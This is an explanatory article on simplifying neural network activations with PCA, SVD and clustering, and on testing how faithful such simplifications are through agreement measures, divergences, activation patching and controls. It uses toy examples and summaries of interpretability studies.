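# Simplifying neural network internals with dimensionality reduction and clustering, and testing the result against the original model

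## How PCA, SVD and clustering simplify a network's internal vectors

Dimensionality reduction and clustering are statistical methods for simplifying large, complicated sets of measurements. Researchers apply them to the vectors that a neural network computes between its input and output. Dimensionality reduction keeps the few directions in which the vectors vary most and drops the others. Clustering sorts the vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the average of its group. Researchers then interpret the simpler version and assume that their findings also hold for the original network.

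*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1991 study in which Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA), the most familiar method of dimensionality reduction, to a small network that read sentences one word at a time. Researchers still use such methods for much the same reason. People can't interpret an internal vector by reading its hundreds or thousands of entries, and single entries rarely help because one entry often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many entries. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they hope that the structure they find in these vectors corresponds to the structure of the computation. The same review notes that PCA and its relatives are no longer the predominant way to decompose language models' internal vectors, since sparse autoencoders can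 find more directions than a vector has entries. PCA and related methods are still common, and they take little compute.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) also give a more ambitious reason to simplify a network: someone who understands roughly how it solves a task should be able to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, including where it will fail. That only works if the simplified version still matches the network in those situations. A good match on familiar inputs does not guarantee this, because of what the simplification methods compute.

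### Hidden states and attention

A neural network is a long calculation made of multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear functions. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights. After that the weights stay fixed, and only the numbers passing through the calculation change from one input to the next. The calculation runs in stages called layers, each of which takes in vectors (lists of numbers) and produces new ones. These internal vectors are called hidden states, or activations. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, a hidden state has 768 entries, so it corresponds to a point in a space with 768 axes.

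Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one hidden state per token through all its layers. Each layer adds two terms to what is already there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions through several attention heads working in parallel.

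A head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three weight matrices, which gives three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To find how much position A should draw on position B, the head takes the dot product of A's query and B's key, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides this score by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector. Softmax then turns all the scores for position A into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table of these weights for every pair of positions is the attention pattern. The head uses A's weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at A.

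An attention head's pattern depends only on its queries and keys. The information in these vectors explains why the head connects the positions it does, so researchers often simplify them.

### Principal components and the singular value decomposition

Suppose a researcher runs *n* inputs through a network and records one hidden state of *d* entries for each as a row of a matrix X. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) describes PCA as a short procedure that first subtracts the average hidden state from every row, which centres the data on zero. It then computes the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/n, a *d*-by-*d* table of how strongly each pair of hidden-state entries varies together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning, and each one's eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along it. The first component is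 the direction of greatest variance, and each later component has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Keeping only the first *k* components simplifies a hidden state *h*. If V_k is the matrix with those *k* directions as its columns and *m* is the average, then *h* is reduced to the *k* numbers z = V_kᵀ(h − m). The projection of *h* is h′ = m + V_k z, which has *d* entries like the original but loses the part of h − m outside the *k* directions.

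Most people compute the principal components with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix X as USVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the columns of V, and S is zero except for the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … along its diagonal. Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, explains that a matrix turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid whose axes have the singular values as their half-lengths, and that the columns of V are the input directions that end up on those axes. When X holds centred data, the columns of V are the principal components and the variance along the *i*-th is s_i²/n. (Some authors divide by n − 1, which changes neither the directions nor their shares of the total variance.) Without centring, the SVD measures spread around zero instead of around the average.

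*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to how a language model represents the software tools it can call. For each tool, the researchers averaged the last-layer hidden states from two or three example requests. They centred these averages, took the SVD, and computed the variance explained by the first *k* components, which is the sum of the first *k* squared singular values divided by the sum of all of them. They then reported the smallest *k* for which this passes 90%. A set of K centred points spans at most K − 1 directions, so a small sample looks low-dimensional whatever the network has learned. To account for this, the researchers compared their figure with the one for random points in a 2,560-dimensional space, which needed more components. They also used matched prompts to find how much of the difference was specific to tools.

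Truncating the SVD after *k* terms gives the rank-*k* approximation

X_k = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s_k u_k v_kᵀ

where u_i and v_i are the columns of U and V. The Eckart–Young theorem states that no other matrix of rank *k* lies closer to X in total squared error. The error that remains is the sum of the squared singular values left out. The theorem also holds for a second measure of distance, the greatest amount by which the two matrices can differ in their effect on a vector of length 1, and there the error is s_{k+1}, the largest singular value left out.

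This is a strong result about reconstruction, but it doesn't cover the network's output, because neither X nor the error measure includes the later layers. Those layers may depend heavily on a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary. PCA ranks directions by variance on the assumption that large variance means interesting structure and small variance means noise. Shlens calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect, and it need not hold for the network's computation.

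Four hidden states with two entries each can illustrate PCA: (8.4, 7.8), (9.6, 6.2), (0.4, 1.8) and (1.6, 0.2). Their average is (5, 4). Their covariance matrix has 16.36 and 9.64 on the diagonal and 11.52 off the diagonal. Its eigenvectors, the principal components, are (0.8, 0.6), with variance 25, and (−0.6, 0.8), with variance 1. The first component therefore explains 25/26 of the variance, or 96%.

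We project the first state onto that component by subtracting the average, which gives (3.4, 3.8), and taking the dot product with (0.8, 0.6), which is 2.72 + 2.28 = 5. Mapping back gives (5, 4) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (9, 7). The second state also maps to (9, 7), and the other two map to (1, 1). No state moves by more than 1.

Suppose the rest of the network computes −0.6x + 0.8y from a hidden state (x, y) and outputs "yes" if the result is positive and "no" otherwise. The original states give 1.2, −0.8, 1.2 and −0.8, so the outputs are yes, no, yes, no. After the projection, all four states give 0.2, so the output is always "yes". Half of the outputs are wrong even though the projection reproduces 96% of the variance, the most any single direction can.

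### Clusters and their centres

Clustering is a coarser simplification that records only which group each vector belongs to, rather than its position along a few directions. The usual method is *k*-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm looks for the division of the vectors into K groups that minimizes the total squared distance between each vector and the average of its group, called the cluster centre.

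Finding the best division exactly is impractical for most data sets, so programs use Lloyd's algorithm. As *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) describes it, the algorithm picks K of the vectors at random as starting centres and assigns every vector to its nearest centre. It then repeatedly moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors and reassigns each vector to the nearest centre. Neither step can increase the total squared distance, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the vectors, so the algorithm must stop. It may stop at a poor division, though, and *Clustering with Distributed Data* (2019) stresses that the result depends heavily on the starting centres.

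Both outcomes can occur with the four hidden states above when K = 2. If the first and third states are the starting centres, the second state, (9.6, 6.2), joins the first because its squared distance is 1.2² + 1.6² = 4 from the first and 9.2² + 4.4² = 104 from the third. The fourth joins the third in the same way. The centres then move to (9, 7) and (1, 1), no vector changes group, and the procedure stops with a total squared distance of 4. These centres are the same replacement vectors that PCA produced.

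If the procedure starts instead with the first and second states as centres, the third state is slightly nearer to the first (squared distance 100 against 104) and the fourth is nearer to the second by the same margin. The centres move to (4.4, 4.8) and (5.6, 3.2). Every vector is now at squared distance 25 from its own centre and 29 from the other, so no vector changes cluster and the procedure is stuck at a total of 100.

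| Original hidden state | Original output | Projection, or best clustering | Output | Poorer clustering | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8.4, 7.8) | yes | (9, 7) | yes | (4.4, 4.8) | yes |
| (9.6, 6.2) | no | (9, 7) | yes | (5.6, 3.2) | no |
| (0.4, 1.8) | yes | (1, 1) | yes | (4.4, 4.8) | yes |
| (1.6, 0.2) | no | (1, 1) | yes | (5.6, 3.2) | no |

The second clustering's reconstruction error is 25 times as large, but it keeps all four outputs because it happens to divide the states along the direction that the later computation uses. The numbers in this example are contrived. In a real network, directions of high variance often do matter, but we can't tell from the size of the reconstruction error whether they do.

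*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combined clustering with PCA. It divided 120,000 hidden states from the seventh layer of GPT-2 into 256 clusters and fitted a separate 16-component PCA in each. It then rebuilt new hidden states, using up to 16 of these local PCAs at a time and therefore at most 256 directions. This captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single PCA with 256 components. Different regions of the space evidently have different main directions, which a single PCA averages over.

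### Looking at the simplified picture and running the simplified model

Researchers use these simplifications in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is to look for patterns in the vectors. They plot hidden states along the first two or three components and colour the points by some property of the input, or they list what the members of each cluster have in common. They do not use the network again after collecting the vectors.

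Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as their binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors learned for successive neutron numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components. This shape is only suggestive, because PCA sometimes produces wave-shaped components from data that contain no oscillation. Kitouni and colleagues discuss this artefact as a danger to their own result.

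They replied in part by running the network on simplified activations. They projected a layer's activations onto the first *k* components, set the remaining components to zero, mapped the result back to a full-length vector, and passed it through the rest of the network. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy. If those components had been meaningless, the predictions should have been much worse.

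This second use relies on a simplified model in the strict sense, meaning the original model with some internal vectors replaced by simpler ones. It has the same weights and is no smaller or faster. The replacement creates a bottleneck at one point, so every later step lacks the information that the simplification removes. Swapping internal vectors during a run to see how the output changes is called activation patching. Here, the vector swapped in is a simplified version of the one it replaces.

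Friedman and colleagues built simplified versions of attention heads using a sample of 1,000 training sequences. In one version, they computed the SVD of a head's keys and queries together and projected every key and query onto the first *k* singular vectors before the head calculated its attention pattern. In another, they ran *k*-means on the keys and queries separately and replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre. The second version turns the head into something close to a lookup table that is easy to read as a list of cases, because the score between a query and a key depends only on which clusters they belong to.

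A simplified model accepts any input that the original accepts, so researchers can run both on data not used for fitting and compare their outputs for each input. A plot can't be tested this way because it produces no outputs.

### Simplifications with and without data

PCA and *k*-means are computed from a sample of hidden states, so their results depend on the sample. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that in the GPT-2 layer mentioned above, 14 of 768 components explain 90% of the variance for prompts containing terms about time, while 33 are needed for prompts containing geographical terms, even though the weights are the same. A reference to "the principal components of layer 7" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

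Suppose a new kind of input in the small example produces the hidden state (2, 8). Relative to the average it is (−3, 4), which is at right angles to the component (0.8, 0.6), so its projection is the average itself, (5, 4), and everything that distinguished the new input is lost. The projection moves this vector by 5, but it never moved a vector in the original sample by more than 1. The variance explained doesn't reflect this error because it describes only the original sample.

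The SVD can also simplify a network's weight matrices, which requires no sample of inputs. For instance, a head's scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices, and a researcher can truncate that product to its *k* strongest terms without running the network. The Eckart–Young theorem then gives a broader guarantee than it does for a sample of hidden states, because the truncated matrix gives a result within s_{k+1} of the true one for any input vector of length 1. However, the truncation doesn't take into account which inputs actually occur. It may use its *k* terms on directions that no real hidden state takes, and a small error in the scores can still grow in later steps.

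Another approach is to impose a simpler rule directly. In a third version of their simplified model, Friedman and colleagues used one-hot attention, which gives all the weight to the key with the highest score, so weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 1, 0 and 0. Earlier work supported this choice, having found that transformers trained on matching brackets put nearly all their attention on a single position. The rule itself, however, has no quantity fitted to a sample.

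Simplifying a model without data avoids errors caused by the researcher's choice of inputs, but the simplified model can still be wrong. An attention head that concentrates on one position for every familiar input may spread its attention over several positions for unusual ones. One-hot attention would then discard attention weights that affect the output.

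## The tests that compare a simplified model with the original

Researchers can compare a simplified model with the original on the hidden states they replaced, the attention pattern that depends on those hidden states, and the final output. Each comparison measures faithfulness, which is how closely the simplified model matches the original. Faithfulness differs from accuracy on the task, because a faithful simplified model also reproduces the original's wrong answers.

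### Comparing vectors, probabilities and answers

Variance explained is the weakest test because it involves only the vectors. For hidden states hᵢ with average m and simplified versions h′ᵢ,

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖hᵢ − h′ᵢ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − m‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and replacing every hidden state with the average scores 0. The formula works for cluster centres as well as projections. A high score doesn't show whether the later layers depend on the discarded part. In the four-state example they did, and half of the outputs were wrong under a projection that kept 96% of the variance.

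Divergences compare probabilities instead. An attention head's weights sum to 1, and so do the probabilities a language model gives to the possible next tokens, so the same formulas apply to both. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

where P comes from the original model and Q from the simplified one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if Q gives zero to anything that has a positive probability under P. One-hot attention does exactly that. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

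JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Friedman and colleagues used to compare attention patterns, ranges from 0 to 0.69 with natural logarithms. When attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 1, 0 and 0, it is about 0.13, while the KL divergence is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can overstate the effect of simplification, since moving attention between two positions with the same value vector doesn't change the attention head's output.

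Output distributions are closer to what people care about, but the divergence between them doesn't show whether the two models give the same top answer. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the simplified model gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The KL divergence is 0.0008, but the top answer has changed. If the probabilities instead go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.70 and 0.30, the top answer stays the same, although the divergence is nearly 400 times as large.

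Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, limits how many answers can change. A top answer can change only where its lead over the runner-up is at most twice the total variation. But *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares language models with altered copies of themselves, reports that this bound is loose, at several times the number of predictions that compression changes. The same paper shows that the relation between KL and changed predictions depends on the text, mostly because people report KL as an average over tokens, which a few tokens with very large divergences can dominate.

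Prediction agreement counts the matching answers directly:

prediction agreement = (inputs on which both models give the same answer) / (all inputs tested)

Equal accuracy doesn't imply high agreement. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after compression, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. Accuracy often stayed about the same while individual answers changed, some from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. Two models that each score 80% agree on only 60% of the questions if they never get the same one wrong. Agreement also ignores confidence, so a simplified model can match every answer even when its top two choices have become almost equally probable.

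The change in loss does register confidence. A language model's loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so the change is

ΔL = average of [log P(y) − log Q(y)]

where y is the actual next token. If we drew y from the original model's own distribution, the expected value of ΔL would be exactly KL(P‖Q), which is never negative. With real text, y comes from whoever wrote it. The simplified model can then do better than the original on some tokens and worse on others, and the gains cancel the losses. A change near zero shows that the simplified model is about as good at predicting text, which is a statement about accuracy more than about faithfulness.

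### Why a perfect match on familiar inputs is weak evidence

Researchers compute all these scores on particular inputs, and the scores may reveal little about other inputs. For example, suppose a network's hidden state is (10a, b), where *a* and *b* are features of the input that each equal +1 or −1, and its output is the sign of *b*. Suppose also that *a* equals *b* throughout the training data.

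The only hidden states in training are then (10, 1) and (−10, −1). They lie on a line through their average, (0, 0), so one principal component explains 100% of the variance and the projection leaves every hidden state unchanged. Prediction agreement is therefore 100%, every divergence is zero and the loss stays the same.

Now let *a* and *b* vary independently, so that all four combinations are equally common.

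| a, b | In training? | Hidden state | Original output | Projection | Simplified output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | yes | (10, 1) | + | (10, 1) | + |
| −1, −1 | yes | (−10, −1) | − | (−10, −1) | − |
| +1, −1 | no | (10, −1) | − | (9.80, 0.98) | + |
| −1, +1 | no | (−10, 1) | + | (−9.80, −0.98) | − |

Agreement falls to 50%, the level expected by chance. The projection depends almost entirely on the larger entry, so the simplified model computes the sign of *a* while the original computes the sign of *b*. The variance explained barely changes, at 98%. Refitting PCA on the new data would make things worse, because the first component would then be (1, 0), which explains 99% of the variance but discards *b*.

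The two models were identical at every point in the training data, so neither a better measure of match nor more data of the same kind could have exposed the difference. Only inputs on which *a* and *b* differ can expose it. Trained networks show milder versions of this problem. When Friedman and colleagues reduced the keys and queries of a bracket-matching transformer to four dimensions, agreement with the original was still nearly 100% on familiar sequences but clearly lower on unfamiliar ones. Deleting small components raises a similar worry in networks that learn an easy feature and a hard one.

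If the simplified model and the original disagree on a fraction *p* of the inputs from some source, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So if a thousand samples produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs from that source.

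Suppose the inputs come from a new source in which no input is more than M times as likely as before. The disagreement rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the models disagree, so it can grow by at most a factor of M, and the bound becomes 3M/n. With n = 1,000 and M = 100, the bound rises from 0.3% to 30%. This is the worst case, in which the shift favours exactly the inputs where the models differ. It occurs in the two-feature example, where inputs with *a* and *b* unequal had probability zero in training, so M is infinite and there is no bound.

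M can be enormous even for shifts that look modest. If sequences consist of 20 independently drawn symbols and one symbol becomes twice as likely, the sequence made up only of that symbol becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. The test would then need more than three million samples without a disagreement to bring the bound below 100%. Agreement may not collapse after such a shift, but the original test can't rule out a collapse.

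### Patching and resampling

Activation patching is a stronger test because researchers choose the change instead of relying on variation already in the data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component evidently matters for recalling where landmarks are.

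A researcher can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If *v* is a vector of length 1, patching from input A into input B along *v* gives

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

In the two-feature network, patching the first entry of (−10, −1) into (10, 1) gives (−10, 1). The output is still "+", so the network doesn't use *a*, which no amount of training data could have shown.

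But the result depends on which direction the researcher tries. Patching along the principal component, from (−10, −1) into (10, 1), changes the whole hidden state to (−10, −1) and flips the output. Someone who tried only this patch would correctly conclude that the component matters, but could not tell that all of its effect comes from the small entry.

Resampling tests the part that a simplification discards. A PCA projection in effect sets every discarded direction to its average value. In resampling, the researcher instead fills those directions with values from another input chosen at random, often called a donor. If the output hardly changes whichever donor is used, the network doesn't depend much on the discarded part, at least over the range of values that the donors cover. This limit matters in the two-feature network, where the discarded direction is zero for every training input,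 so donors from the training data change nothing and the test passes.

Patching can detect more than tests on the data alone because it produces hidden states that never occur in the data, such as (−10, 1). These states also make the results harder to interpret, since the network may process them in ways it doesn't use in normal operation.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues built a three-unit network to show how this can mislead. It takes a number *x*, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output is therefore always *x*, and it comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant.

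The next patch is along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines the disconnected entry and the dormant one and leaves out the third. The network runs on x = 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1), and the patch comes from x = 5, with hidden state (5, 0, 5). The formula adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third entry would have produced the same output, but here the patch carries the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected entry into the dormant one.

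Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. The model's task was to complete sentences such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model does this and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that has a desired effect on the output when patched. Patching the direction it found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores before softmax.

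The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but outputs a vector of 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect dropped to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation gave −8%, so the model became slightly more confident in the right name. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

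DAS also clearly succeeded in the hidden state that runs through all the layers, where it found a direction whose patching reversed the preference (140.7%). Removing the part of that direction that the relevant later heads couldn't use made little difference (127.5%). Everything that earlier layers contribute at that position passes through this hidden state, so a dormant side route is much less likely there. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in such bottlenecks and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

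Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. In the three-unit network, both sides treat the third entry, (0, 0, 1), as a genuine direction. But that vector also has a component that has no effect on the output. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. By this calculation, the direction that carries the signal would fail the test.

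The calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector unscaled. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and scaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) up to that length moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues, however, expected scaling to strengthen their case. Scaling what remains of (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect. In a network with a single output, the test can't distinguish a genuine direction from a dormant one, so the toy example gives little support to either side. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

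Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are more substantial. The patch in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch that moves a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the score difference by about half without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the balance by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Another experiment, on recalling facts, fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues doubt that such a direction would work for any other pair.

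The two groups agree on more than the titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the main hidden state. They accept that such directions will be common in MLPs but consider them ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, and the random-weights result supports them, because a direction that also appears in a random layer is poor evidence of something the layer learned. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

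Later work has studied how often this happens. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention all push hidden states away from the ones a network normally produces. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues consider the shift harmless when later layers ignore it and harmful when it triggers a computation that normal inputs don't. They add that harm also depends on the claim being made, since triggering such a computation is no problem for someone who only wants to control the output.

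In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways do nothing on any of the test prompts, and switching them off shows which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with pathways that push individual units outside their normal range. The planted pathways produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful patches. These misleading patches usually left the hidden state closer to natural states than the genuine ones did, so a large distance from the natural range was not a reliable sign of a misleading patch on this task.

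In unmodified models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. There was one exception: when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task looked suspect. The low rate elsewhere is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which single units behaved abnormally, but at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

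The risk is greatest for directions that an optimiser selects for their effect on the output. PCA and *k*-means don't use the output, so they have no particular tendency to find dormant pathways. But a projection can still produce hidden states that the network never encounters, such as (9.80, 0.98) in the two-feature example.

### When the score is higher for the worse model

Researchers also use these measures to choose between candidate explanations, and a measure can fail at this even when it seems reasonable for each candidate alone. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly perform some task. To evaluate a circuit, researchers keep its connections and replace the signals on all the others with activations from another prompt (resampling), with averages or with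 zeros. The usual faithfulness score is the negative KL divergence between the intact model's output distribution and the circuit's, averaged over prompts.

Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They computed each circuit's faithfulness score on 100 prompts and measured its behaviour on 100 others, using resampling for both. On most tasks, they measured behaviour as agreement with the intact model's answers, including its mistakes. On one task, which asks for a year later than a given year, they measured accuracy, counting any valid year as correct. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score scored worse on behaviour.

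Four automated methods produced the circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time by patching, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on four tasks in pretrained language models and the average performance loss among those pairs, in percentage points.

| Method | Replacement from other prompts | Replacement with averages | Replacement with zeros |
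|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, the score was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The losses in that column are small, and a difference of one or two points amounts to one or two of the 100 test prompts, so chance probably explains some of the reversals. Chance is less likely to explain the results with zeros, where the score was higher for the worse Edge-SP circuit in 43% of pairs. In those pairs, the circuit with the higher score was worse by almost 12 points on average. Two other scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, had similar error rates with resampling.

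Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the replaced signals. The components that remain still receive input from outside the circuit, and a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs whose error also appeared on the second set of prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring the signals into about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

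They don't propose the repair as a better score, since the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't compute. Their measure of behaviour is also limited, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model through a different computation. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit is poor by the field's standards. A published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of answers under resampling, compared with 99% for a published circuit for the Mary-and-John task. When PCA is used to simplify hidden states, it puts averages in the discarded directions, so comparing two projections by KL alone could mislead in the same way. It makes sense to repeat the comparison with resampled values and to check agreement on separate inputs.

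### Controls, and what each test can support

A control shows what score an analysis produces when there is nothing to find. Researchers run the same analysis on a network with random weights or on data with shuffled labels, and only the excess over that score counts as evidence of learned structure. The random MLP in the GPT-2 experiment was such a control, as was the untrained network in the study of a transformer trained on sequences with known hidden states. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which automatic descriptions of a network's features got high interpretability scores even for random structure. In a positive control, researchers plant something and check that their test finds it. Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed how much their own check would miss, which a run on random weights could not have shown.

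Even a well-controlled result supports only some kinds of claim. Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and evidence for a claim at one level doesn't by itself justify a claim at the next. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Observation can establish that certain activations predict refusal. Intervention can establish that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as the claim that a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt to which it gave a harmful answer.

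Variance explained and plots of principal components are observations, while running a simplified model and patching are interventions. Joshi and colleagues stress that a successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to change the output under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the component is necessary, since other paths through the network may have the same effect, or that it is the only mechanism. It also doesn't show that the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt, such as new attempts to get around the refusal.

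Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This was a pilot study, and it matched verbs such as "encodes" to steps of the ladder, though a paper may use those verbs more loosely. They blame unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

Pragmatic researchers might answer that a method needs no such theory if it works on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on those tasks is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail elsewhere. In the two-feature network, the explanation "the output is the sign of *a*" passes every comparison on the training data but fails on half of the inputs when *a* and *b* no longer vary together. Ruling it out requires inputs or patches that vary *a* and *b* separately, or a proof that covers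 all inputs. Such proofs are so far practical only for very small networks, such as a transformer that finds the largest number in a list.

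## Recurrent networks turned into finite-state machines by clustering

The earliest of the eight cases dates from around 1990, when researchers began reducing small recurrent networks to machines with a few states. The networks read strings of symbols, and the machines give an answer for strings of any length, so researchers can compare the two on strings much longer or stranger than the ones they built the machine from. But these networks feed each hidden state back into the next step, so a small error from the simplification can grow as the string goes on.

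### Recurrent networks and finite automata

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a hidden state and updates it with the same function at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the symbol at step *t*. In the simplest kind, the Elman network, *f* multiplies the old hidden state and the input vector by weight matrices, adds the results and applies tanh, a function that squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. Two later kinds, the GRU and the LSTM, add gates that control how much of the old hidden state survives each step. In most of the work below, the network classifies its last hidden state as "accept" or "reject", and the strings that it accepts make up its language.

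A deterministic finite automaton does the same job with a finite list of states. One of them is the start state, some are accepting states, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it ends in an accepting state. Two states are enough to accept the strings of 0s and 1s that have an even number of 1s: reading a 1 switches between the states, and reading a 0 changes nothing. (Below, "hidden state" always means the network's vector, and "state" alone means a state of the automaton.)

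The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular. Recognising one takes only a fixed amount of memory, however long the string is. The language of balanced brackets is not regular, because a recogniser has to track how many brackets are open, and that number has no limit. A finite automaton can therefore be right only up to some fixed nesting depth, which is the largest number of brackets open at once. For example, (()) has depth 2.

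### From hidden states to an automaton

In 1991 Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a recipe that later work has mostly kept:

1. Collect hidden states and divide the space they lie in into regions. Each region becomes a state.
2. From each region, feed in each symbol and record which region the network moves to.
3. Join these transitions into an automaton that starts in the region of the initial hidden state.
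4. Minimise the automaton by merging states that behave identically whatever symbols follow.

Their partition divides the range of each hidden-state entry into *q* equal intervals. With *N* entries, this gives *q*^*N* regions, although a network usually visits only some of them.

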